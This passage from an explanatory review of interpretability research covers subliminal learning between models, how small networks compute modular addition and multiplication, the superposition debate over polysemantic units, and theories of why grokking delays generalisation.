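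The teacher and student may not need to share starting weights either. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found subliminal learning between language models that didn't share starting weights, training text, size or even design. It also found that neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimiser was necessary. The earlier *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that a shared start is needed, treating the teacher as essentially a random network that turns its preferences into arbitrary changes in the numbers. On that view, only a student with the same internal structure could recover the preference from those changes.

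That study used base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the further training that turns them into chat assistants. This may explain part of the disagreement, and the earlier results may still hold for the chat models in which researchers found them. But those results can't give general conditions for subliminal learning in language models. This is a particular problem for the steering-vector account, which was supposed to explain why traits don't pass between different models. Traits sometimes do pass between different base models, and swapping the teacher and the student can change how well they transfer.

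## Reverse engineering: what the small networks compute

Experiments on training and data show which conditions produce a surprising ability, but not what the finished network calculates. Reverse engineering tries to work that out from the weights. Its best-known success concerns grokking, or delayed generalisation. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add modulo 113 and found that it used trigonometry to do so.

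The network had one layer, with four attention heads followed by 512 hidden units, and about 226,000 weights. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The network trained on 30% of them, using the whole training set at every step. It soon got the training sums right, but its accuracy on the others didn't approach 100% until around step 10,000. As in the experiments by Power and colleagues, each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input suggested a circle or an angle.

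### Addition by rotation

On a clock face, adding three hours means turning the hand by a quarter of a circle. The network adds in much the same way, but it uses five circles at once and spaces the numbers differently on each. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle

wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113

and 2π is a full turn. The network's five frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The calculation has three steps:

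1. Convert the numbers to angles. The first weights turn a into cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa) for each frequency, and do the same for b.
2. Add the angles. The attention heads and hidden units combine these values according to two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb)
   sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb)
3. Score every possible answer c. The last weights use a third identity:
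   cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) = cos(wₖ(a + b))cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a + b))sin(wₖc)
   The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the five frequencies.

A cosine is largest, at 1, when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. The right answer therefore gets the highest possible score on all five circles.

For example, 50 + 80 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. On the circle with frequency 14, the number 50 is at 70.1° and 80 is at 328.1°. These angles add up to 398.2°, which is 38.2° past a full turn, the same angle as 17. The table gives the scores for the right answer and three wrong ones, with all frequencies weighted equally.

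| Frequency | Score for 17 | Score for 18 | Score for 25 | Score for 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

With a single circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, the numbers 17 and 25 are only 3.2° apart, so their scores are nearly the same. But they are almost opposite each other at frequency 35, so the total for 25 is much lower. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 1 and 33, at 2.59 each. The real network weights the frequencies somewhat unequally, so its totals differ, but the cosines reinforce each other at the right answer in the same way.

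### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues offer four lines of evidence. The first is that periodic patterns appear throughout the network. The researchers used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves as a chord can be split into notes. Of 56 possible frequencies, the weights that encode the numbers made substantial use of only six, and the rest of the network used five of those.

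The weights from the hidden units to the logits also have the predicted form. They can be written almost entirely in terms of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, with a remainder less than 0.55% of the size of the original. Along these directions, the activity of the hidden units follows the cosine or sine of wₖ(a + b), which explains 93% to 98% of its variance.

The third line of evidence comes from single hidden units. For 433 of the 512 units, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in the unit's activation.

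The last line of evidence is the strongest because it tests whether the network uses this structure. It comes from ablation, in which researchers remove or replace part of a network and measure the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Blocking the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

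Some ablations improved the network. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, from an already tiny 0.00000024. The more important result is that the network did no worse without the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

### What happened during the delay

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could go back and measure how much of it was present at each point in training. They used two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in performance and are causally tied to it.

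Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in its logits. It falls as the general method becomes good enough to work by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when only the key frequencies are removed. A memorised list of answers need not be periodic, so it should be spread across all frequencies, and removing the key ones should leave it largely intact. Excluded loss therefore rises when the network stops relying on memorised answers for its training sums.

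| | Memorisation | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 0 to 1,400 | 1,400 to 9,400 | 9,400 to 14,000 |
| Restricted loss | Stays high | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Test loss | Stays high | Stays high | Drops suddenly |

The general method developed for about 8,000 steps while the test loss barely changed. The sudden improvement came at the end, as the network lost its memorised answers. Weight decay probably drove both stages. The trigonometric method works with smaller weights than the memorised answers need, so once it worked, weight decay could shrink the memorised part without harming performance on the training sums. The overall size of the weights fell during circuit formation and then dropped sharply during cleanup.

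In this set-up, networks never generalised without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages memorising). Regularisation is not always necessary, as Power and colleagues' training run on division showed.

Researchers could not have used restricted loss as a warning, because calculating it requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and these vary from one network to another. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell from these curves when the sudden drop will come.

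### Clock and pizza

The detailed evidence comes from one network, though Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results with other random seeds, depths and prime numbers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes how Zhong and colleagues later found a second method that a network can use to add, which they called the "pizza", and named the original one the "clock".

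Both methods start by placing a and b on a circle. The clock adds their angles and so ends up at another point on the circle. The pizza takes the average of the two points, which usually lies inside the circle:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The right-hand side shows that the average lies on a line through the centre, at half the angle of the sum. Its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are.

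For example, on a clock face, the average of the positions of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3. So does the average of 1 and 5, though closer to the centre. The average of 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on a clock, so a network using this method has to treat the whole line from 3 to 9 as meaning 6. The pair 12 and 6 also adds up to 6, but its average is the centre, which gives no direction, so the network has to rely on other frequencies for such pairs.

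Small changes to training can determine which method a network learns. Among the networks that McCracken and colleagues studied, those with attention fixed to be equal for both numbers used the pizza method, and those that could adjust their attention used the clock method. Zhong and colleagues found both methods in the same network. Knowing which method a network uses helps predict its mistakes, because a pizza network should be least certain about pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite each other on its circles, a weakness that a clock network doesn't have.

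### Rearranging five objects

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, asked whether the same idea explains a much wider class of tasks. Modular addition is one example of a group, a set with a suitable rule for combining any two of its members. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where two rearrangements are combined by doing one after the other. The order matters here, unlike in addition.

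Mathematicians can represent the members of a group by matrices, so that multiplying two matrices matches combining the two members. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks do the same. For inputs a and b, the network finds the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal and c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c. If c is the right answer, it exactly cancels a followed by b. The product is then the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the score works out as 2cos(wₖ(a + b − c)). The clock method is therefore a special case.

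In a network trained on the five objects, the logits closely matched two of the available representations. One assigns each rearrangement +1 or −1, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other assigns it a 4 by 4 matrix. Together they explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part of the logits lowered the test loss by 70%. The network learned the first representation by about step 250 and the second at around step 50,000.

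Networks trained with different seeds learned different representations, in different orders. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguish strong universality, in which similar training always produces the same circuits, from weak universality, in which networks share a general principle but differ in the details. They found evidence for the weak form and against the strong one, and concluded that studying one network isn't enough to understand others trained the same way.

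Even the weak form soon came into question. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues trained networks on rearrangements under identical conditions and concluded that the networks used cosets instead of matrices. A coset is a set of group members that share a certain property, for example all the rearrangements that put object 3 in position 1. If the first rearrangement puts object 3 in position 2, and the second moves whatever is in position 2 to position 1, the combined rearrangement belongs to that coset. With enough facts like this, a network can identify the answer without multiplying matrices.

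Some of the 2023 evidence fits both accounts. Chughtai and colleagues showed that the weights encoding the rearrangements use only 17 of 120 possible directions, 16 for the 4 by 4 matrices and one for the even-or-odd representation. But apart from a constant, a full list of which object is in which position contains the same information as the 4 by 4 matrix, so a network that used those facts would show much the same pattern in its weights. To settle the dispute, researchers have to determine how the hidden units combine the two inputs, which is harder than determining how the network represents its inputs and outputs.

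### A common template

McCracken and colleagues argue that the rival accounts describe different versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about identifying a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers fit each remainder, but only 10 fits both.

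This exact method doesn't work modulo 113, because 113 is prime. The proposal is that networks use an approximate version. In the worked example, a hidden unit tuned to frequency 14 that responds to the answer 17 also responds almost as strongly to 9 and 25, and a little less to 1 and 33. These numbers form an "approximate coset". Units with other frequencies respond to other sets of numbers, and the sets overlap at the right answer. Clock and pizza networks compute these responses differently, but both end up with units of this kind.

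The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. For addition modulo n with m randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, four frequencies are enough for an even chance of a lead greater than a tenth of the maximum score. The number required grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and in simpler networks, for both prime and composite n. However, a network with one hidden layer and no trainable encoding of its inputs learns every available frequency (56 for n = 113). Adding a second hidden layer or a trainable encoding sharply reduces the number.

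This is a good explanation of why so many different networks end up with only a few frequencies. But it unifies the clock and the pizza by leaving out how each combines its inputs, which the original disagreement was about. The extension to rearrangements is still a conjecture. It fits the findings of Stander and colleagues, since exact cosets are a special case of approximate ones, but McCracken and colleagues mainly tested modular addition.

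### Multiplication in the wrong basis

Networks can also grok modular multiplication, but until recently their method seemed much messier. Earlier studies split the learned weights into waves, as Nanda and colleagues had, and found every frequency present. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that the apparent mess came from how researchers had ordered the numbers.

Every whole number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113. For example, 17 is 3⁵, 27 is 3³ and 7 is 3⁸. Multiplying 17 by 27 therefore means adding the exponents 5 and 3, which gives 3⁸, or 7. (The ordinary product is 459, which is four times 113 plus 7.) The exponent is called the discrete logarithm, and it turns multiplication modulo 113 into addition modulo 112.

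Nguyen trained the same type of network as Nanda and colleagues, with the same settings, on multiplication. The results looked very different when Nguyen sorted the numbers by their exponents.

| | Numbers in normal order | Numbers sorted by exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Key frequencies in the encoding | None | 4 |
| Concentration on a few frequencies (0 = evenly spread, 1 = fully concentrated) | 0.071 | 0.579 |
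| Hidden units tuned to a single frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The network therefore appears to use the clock method on the exponents. Nguyen found similarly concentrated frequencies for ten primes between 59 and 113, with four to seven key frequencies each.

The evidence is weaker than for addition because Nguyen reports no ablations showing that the network depends on these frequencies. Nguyen also calls the mechanism universal, although it appeared in only about 80% of random seeds, and what the networks from the other 20% compute remains unexplained.

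Even so, the result shows that a network may have a simple method even when nobody can see one. It also shows how much this kind of work depends on prior knowledge. Nguyen knew which order to try because mathematicians have known about discrete logarithms for centuries, but nobody has a comparable theory of recognising cats or writing essays.

### Thirty-two weights understood, 432 not

ARC sets a much stricter standard for AlgZoo, its collection of tiny networks. An explanation counts only if researchers can use it to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on examples. The estimate should also be at least as accurate as one obtained by testing the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

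ARC also checks whether an explanation is complete by adding up the coincidences it leaves unexplained. If an explanation relies on two weights happening to agree to within one part in a thousand, for instance, that adds about ten bits of "surprise" to the total. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights.

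The ten-weight network that picks the smaller of two numbers passes this test. The plane of possible inputs divides into wedges, and the difference between the network's two logits is linear within each one. ARC worked out the sign of the difference in each wedge and found that the network errs only in thin slivers where the two numbers are almost equal. The error rate calculated from the area of those slivers closely matches the measured rate. Finding the error rate by testing would take tens of thousands of examples. The total surprise was about 40 bits, which ARC considers a plausible match for the selection that training applied.

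The largest network that ARC "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 weights. It finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC had to use approximate symmetries in the weights to keep the calculation manageable, and its researchers are less sure that this explanation is complete. But they learned enough to build a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

ARC next closely studied the 432-weight network, which looks for the second-largest of ten numbers. Checking every piece is no longer practical, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the length of the input. ARC found that five of the network's 16 hidden units form a nearly separate group that tracks maximum values, in some cases leaving out one particular recent number. The researchers extended this idea to build a network by hand, which has 22 hidden units and is 99% accurate. But they couldn't use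 it to explain by calculation why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time.

Readers of the post made some progress. One comment, which begins *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, describes the activity of four hidden units with a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and the time since the largest appeared. The formula explains 99.2% of the variance, but ten of the other units remained unexamined. Another reader found that removing almost any part of the network badly hurt its accuracy, so no part is obviously irrelevant. When that reader set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100%, which suggests that the network's mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) still described these models as remarkably hard to interpret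 fully.

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand. Researchers can explain a network with 226,000 weights but not one with 432, partly because the standards for an explanation differ. Nanda and colleagues identified the larger network's main algorithm and showed that the network depends on it, but they did not try to derive the network's accuracy from its weights. Modular addition is also an unusually regular task, in which the same few waves account for thousands of weights.

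### Units that respond to unrelated things

In image classifiers, researchers don't know the right algorithm in advance, so they usually start by asking what each unit responds to. Many units seem to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these units polysemantic. A famous one in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions units in vision models that respond to both poetry and dice. Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one possible explanation for it.

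The superposition hypothesis holds that a network can represent more features than it has units, by assigning each feature a direction that involves several units. Suppose a network has two units and needs to represent three features. It could use the directions

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

which are 120° apart. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activity by that feature's direction, adds up the products and replaces negative results with zero. If only A is present, A reads 1 and the others read 0. If A and B are both present, each reads 0.5 and C still reads 0. But if all three are present, they cancel out and nothing is left. The scheme therefore works well only when features rarely occur together. Each unit also responds to more than one feature, as the cat-and-car unit seemed to. With hundreds of units, there is room for far more directions that barely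 interfere with each other.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks. Its researchers knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration. The evidence for real image classifiers is less direct. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to re-express a network's activity as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time. The method split some polysemantic units in InceptionV1's early layers into cleaner features. It also found curve detectors that fill gaps in the set researchers had identified from single units. Superposition would explain these results, but they don't show that the network mixed features because it ran out of units.

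### Were the classic examples misread?

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, presenting this as a working hypothesis. Cammarata had worked on the research that made the cat-and-car unit famous, and now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models.

The most important evidence comes from a training experiment on InceptionV1. When researchers first studied this network, they could interpret almost none of the units in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary architectural improvements originally designed to help deep layers learn better. In the new network, 99% to 100% of the last layer's units were easy to interpret. If a shortage of units had caused the mixing, a network of the same size should still have shown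 it. Cammarata blames the old architecture, along with weak tools that made the late layers look more confusing than they were.

Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Units in the smaller versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one unit for cars in general, while a larger one had separate units for many types of car. Superposition suggests that the smaller networks should instead have combined unrelated things in the same unit.

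The essay also reinterprets the original examples. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports the essay's claim that the cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape found in both cat faces and car fronts. In another classic example, a circuit seemed to spread a car feature across several dog units, supposedly so that later units could recover it from the combination. Cammarata now says that no later unit uses that combination.

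The retraining experiment is strong evidence that an image classifier of this size doesn't have to be full of mixed units. It is weaker evidence about why the original network had them, because the new network differs in both weights and architecture. Cammarata retrained the original architecture, followed some of its least interpretable units, and found that they had expanded to cover neighbouring concepts instead of combining arbitrary ones. But "easy to interpret" is partly a matter of judgement, and people are good at finding similarities between two pictures. The V-shape explanation would be more convincing if someone used it to predict the unit's response to new images, including V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars.

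Other researchers were divided. In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition, found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, the author of ARC's post on AlgZoo, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata accepts that some readers took the claims too far, and that it's still unclear how much combinations of units matter.

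### The dispute in language models

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, counted positive and negative activity in the same unit as separate cases. About 90% of the cases had one main function, and another 7% had two related ones. These figures depend on what counts as one function and how much weak activity the researchers include.

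In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude from more systematic evidence that the hidden units of language models are sparse (few of them matter at a time) and that short descriptions can capture and predict what they do.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each unit adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One unit in a Llama model made the word "John" more likely for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of a Gospel. A unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. However, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many units, so even readable units may not explain much individually.

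Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in a language model's residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the hidden units, which are separate from it. Linsefors suggests that there is more need for compression in the residual stream, and that having superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that's right, the units could be fairly clean even though the signals passing between them are not.

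The number of units involved could still make these models hard to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many hidden units each of 23 open language models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more units that it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

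## Theory: why generalisation is delayed, and whether the delay can be predicted

Researchers know which settings lengthen the delay in grokking, and for modular addition they also know what the network builds during it. These findings don't explain why a network that already gets every training example right keeps changing, or why the change takes so long. Several theories try to explain both. A useful theory should also let a researcher estimate, before training starts, how long the delay will be, which is a much harder test than fitting a curve afterwards.

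### Waiting for the weights to shrink

Liu and colleagues, who produced grokking in a digit classifier by enlarging its starting weights, attribute the delay to a mismatch between the training loss and the test loss. They trained networks with the weight norm fixed at many different values and plotted both losses against the norm. The training loss is high for very small weights, then falls to nearly zero and stays there as the norm grows. The test loss is lowest in a middle range and rises again for larger weights. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training examples perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Its training loss is flat, so the gradient is close to zero and only weight decay still moves the weights.

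The length of the wait follows from a short calculation. Let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and λ the strength of weight decay. Each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. If the gradient contributes nothing, the weight norm after t steps is

w(t) = w₀(1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≈ w₀ exp(−ηλt)

where w₀ is the norm at the start of the wait. If the network generalises when the norm has fallen to w_c, then

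t = ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ)

Suppose the weights have to shrink to a third of their size and the learning rate is 0.001.

| Weight decay | Predicted wait (steps) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 |
| 0.1 | 11,000 |
| 0.01 | 110,000 |

The delay depends less on the size of the weights, w₀, than on the weight decay, because the formula uses only the logarithm of w₀. With a weight decay of 0.1, doubling w₀ adds about 6,900 steps, while halving the weight decay doubles the delay.

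The formula accounts for the inverse relationship between delay and weight decay that Liu and colleagues measured. In modular addition, it held across roughly two orders of magnitude. In the digit classifier, it held for decays between about 0.1 and 1, but with very weak decay the network generalised sooner than the formula predicts, presumably because something else in training also helped.

The absolute numbers are less convincing. Liu and colleagues used the same modular addition set-up as Nanda and colleagues, whose network took about 10,000 steps to generalise with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. If shrinkage alone took that long, the norm would have to fall by a factor of about 22,000, which isn't plausible.

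Liu and colleagues have a second stage to account for tasks like this. In a simplified addition task, the weights first shrink until the training loss is about to rise. They then drift along that boundary while the network's encoding of the numbers becomes more orderly. The total time is

t = (L + h tan θ) / (ηλ)

where L is the logarithm of the total shrinkage, h is how much the encoding has to improve, and θ is the angle of the boundary. More training data makes the angle smaller, which would explain why networks with more data generalise sooner. But h and θ come from a deliberately simple model, so the formula can't give a date for a real network.

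*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the delay, both of which depend in the same way on the logarithm of the norm ratio. Its 293 training runs covered modular addition, modular multiplication and sparse parity, a task in which the network must find the relevant inputs among irrelevant ones. A model in which the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay explained 97% of the variation in the delay, and one in which it is inversely proportional to the learning rate explained 92%. The law holds only up to a constant factor, and the ratio includes the norm after generalisation, which a researcher can measure only when the run is over.

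### Two circuits in competition

Shrinking the weights helps only if smaller weights give better answers on new examples. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason why they should. It treats the network as a mixture of two circuits, which are internal mechanisms that turn inputs into logits. One circuit memorises the training examples and the other generalises.

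Even when every training answer is right, larger logits can lower the cross-entropy loss further by raising the probability of the right answers. Larger logits require larger weights, which weight decay penalises in proportion to the square of their norm. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm. If the memorising circuit needs a norm of 40 to produce certain logits and the general circuit needs 30, their penalties are in the ratio 1,600 to 900. Training can then lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one.

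On this account, grokking occurs only when a general circuit is more efficient than a memorising one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues simulated this with two lookup tables, one general and one memorising, whose strengths could be adjusted. The test loss fell late, as in grokking. When they made the general table less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both tables learned at the same speed, there was no delay. This shows that these conditions are sufficient for grokking, though real networks might grok for other reasons.

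The theory predicts a critical training set size, below which memorising is more efficient than the general circuit, because each extra example should increase the parameter norm needed for memorising but not for the general circuit. Varma and colleagues checked this premise with networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise. As the training set grew, these networks needed a larger norm to reach the same logits, while networks that used the general method didn't.

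From this they predicted a reversal that nobody had reported, which they call ungrokking. They trained a network on every sum modulo 113, so that it answered all of them correctly, and then continued training on a small subset of those sums. If the subset was smaller than the critical size, the network should go back to memorising and lose its ability to answer the other sums. The critical size should also be the same for any strength of weight decay, because the strength affects both circuits alike.

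Both predictions came true. Test accuracy dropped sharply from nearly perfect to nearly zero below a certain subset size, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. The same happened on several other tasks. Knowing only that weight decay favours good solutions would have given no reason to expect these results.

Near the critical size, the theory also allows a network to end up with a mixture of both circuits, though it doesn't require one. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums each. At least six finished with middling accuracy, such as 83%, long after memorising their examples. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data and then generalised fully.

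Varma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say why the general circuit develops more slowly, and that their explanation depends on weight decay, although networks sometimes grok without it. They suggest that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, but less strongly than weight decay does.

### From fixed features to learned ones

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for delayed generalisation in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. In "lazy" training, the weights change so little that the hidden layers' features stay close to those produced by the random starting weights, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. In "rich" training, the features change.

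Large starting weights encourage lazy training. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, and training has to raise that output by 1. If both weights start at 10, raising each by 0.05, or 0.5%, is enough. If both start at 1, each has to grow by 41%. This would explain why larger starting weights delay generalisation in a digit classifier.

According to Kumar and colleagues, the delay arises when three conditions hold:

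- The starting features are poorly suited to the labels, so fitting the training examples with them doesn't help on new ones.
- There is enough data for the network to generalise eventually, but not so much that training and test loss fall together.
- The network starts in the lazy regime.

They support this with experiments on MNIST, one-layer transformers and networks that learn to imitate other networks. Weight decay isn't one of the conditions, though it can speed up the change. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses the process mathematically. The network quickly reaches a solution that fits the training data, then drifts slowly through other solutions that fit equally well, towards one with a smaller norm. Without weight decay, the transition tends to come much later and be less sharp.

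### Progress that the loss doesn't show

A network might also appear to be stuck because the usual measurements don't register its progress. In the sparse parity task, for example, the input is a row of n bits, and the label depends on whether an odd or even number of k secret bits are on. The values of fewer than k secret bits give no information about the label. With 40 bits and three secret ones, there are 9,880 possible triples, and a network that had found only two of the three bits would still predict the label no better than chance.

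*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) found that many kinds of network learn this task, with sudden jumps in their training curves. It shows mathematically that the gradient favours the secret bits from the beginning and gradually amplifies the right solution. The loss and the error rate don't reflect this gradual progress, so training can look like a random search that suddenly finds the right bits.

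A small calculation shows how this is possible. Take five bits, write each as +1 or −1, and let the label be the product of the first two. A hidden unit adds up the five bits and is active when the sum is positive. Early in training, the push on the weight for a bit is proportional to the average of

label × bit × (1 if the unit is active, otherwise 0)

over all 32 inputs. For each of the two secret bits this average is 0.1875, and for each of the other three it is −0.0625. So the secret bits get a push three times as strong, in the opposite direction, while the network is still no better than chance. With more bits the differences are much smaller and take longer to build up.

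This explains how a sudden jump can follow steady progress, as the progress measures for modular addition also suggest, but not why a network would memorise its training examples first.

### A proof without a neural network

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking can occur in ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Their proof, which they describe as the first complete one, shows that the model fits its training data early, continues to do badly on new data long afterwards, and eventually generalises.

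A model with two weights can show the delay. It predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, the right answer is always 0, and the only training example is x = (1, 0). Both weights start at 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the weight decay is 0.001. Each training step multiplies θ₁ by 0.8999, because the example and the decay both push it towards zero. The same step multiplies θ₂ by 0.9999, because x₂ is 0 in the training example and so only the decay shrinks θ₂. The training prediction falls below 0.01 after 44 steps, while the prediction for a new example, x = (0, 1), takes about 46,000 steps to fall that far.

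In the general theorem, the model has many more features than examples, so the data don't affect most directions in its space of weights, and only weight decay can remove the random starting values there. The delay is again inversely proportional to weight decay, and increases with the logarithm of the size of the starting weights. In one of the paper's standard set-ups, with 1,000 features, 100 examples, a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, the bound implies that the test error stays above 0.01 for at least about 12,000 steps. Measured delays followed the predicted trends closely, and delays in a small neural network trained to output zero followed them more loosely.

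So neither a neural network nor a change of features is necessary for grokking. But this doesn't show that shrinkage fully explains grokking in modular addition. In ridge regression the useful features are there from the start and training only has to remove the leftovers, whereas a network learning to add has to build its sines and cosines first. The proof also assumes noiseless data that a linear model can fit exactly. Xu and colleagues tried to prove that a shift from lazy to rich training also causes grokking, but couldn't.

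### Generalising while the weights grow

The best-known grokking run, on division modulo 97, used no weight decay. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why grokking can happen without weight decay and why it often doesn't.

Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss by multiplying all its logits by the same number. If the correct class has a logit of 4 and the only other class has a logit of 0, doubling both cuts the loss from 0.018 to 0.0003. This scaling doesn't change the network's answer on any input. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorisation, the training steps pointed largely in the direction that scales the logits, which in most cases means scaling up the weights. In the output layers, the cosine of the angle between the training steps and this direction reached 0.9. On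 this account, generalisation is late because training mostly makes the network more confident in the answers it already gives.

Eventually the logits become too large for the computer's arithmetic. Standard 32-bit numbers hold about seven significant digits, so adding 0.00000004 to 1 gives exactly 1. When the right answer's logit leads the others by about 17, this rounding removes their contributions to softmax. The loss and the gradient for the right answer both become exactly zero, and learning stops. A network without weight decay may reach this point before it has made any progress on the test examples.

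Prieto and colleagues tested this by changing the arithmetic. Using 64-bit numbers in softmax postponed the collapse and let the networks improve for longer. They also replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

With this change, networks grokked without weight decay in settings where they had previously only memorised. Their weight norm rose substantially as they did so, which shows that a falling norm isn't necessary for grokking.

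In another experiment, they removed from each training step the part that points along the current weights:

∇L − (θᵀ∇L / θᵀθ) θ

where θ is the vector of all the weights and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The initial period of memorising disappeared, and one network learned subtraction modulo 113 perfectly within 400 steps. This experiment fits the weight-norm account as well, because steps at right angles to the weights hardly change their norm. Liu and colleagues had nearly removed the delay by holding the norm constant.

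The delay also depends on how the input numbers are encoded. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random 14-bit code instead of its usual separate input, memorising became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together. The task was still modular addition, so the task alone doesn't cause the delay.

### Holding the weight norm fixed

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concluded that the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalisation was still unclear. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), Truong, Doan and colleagues investigated the link by intervening directly on small networks learning modular addition.

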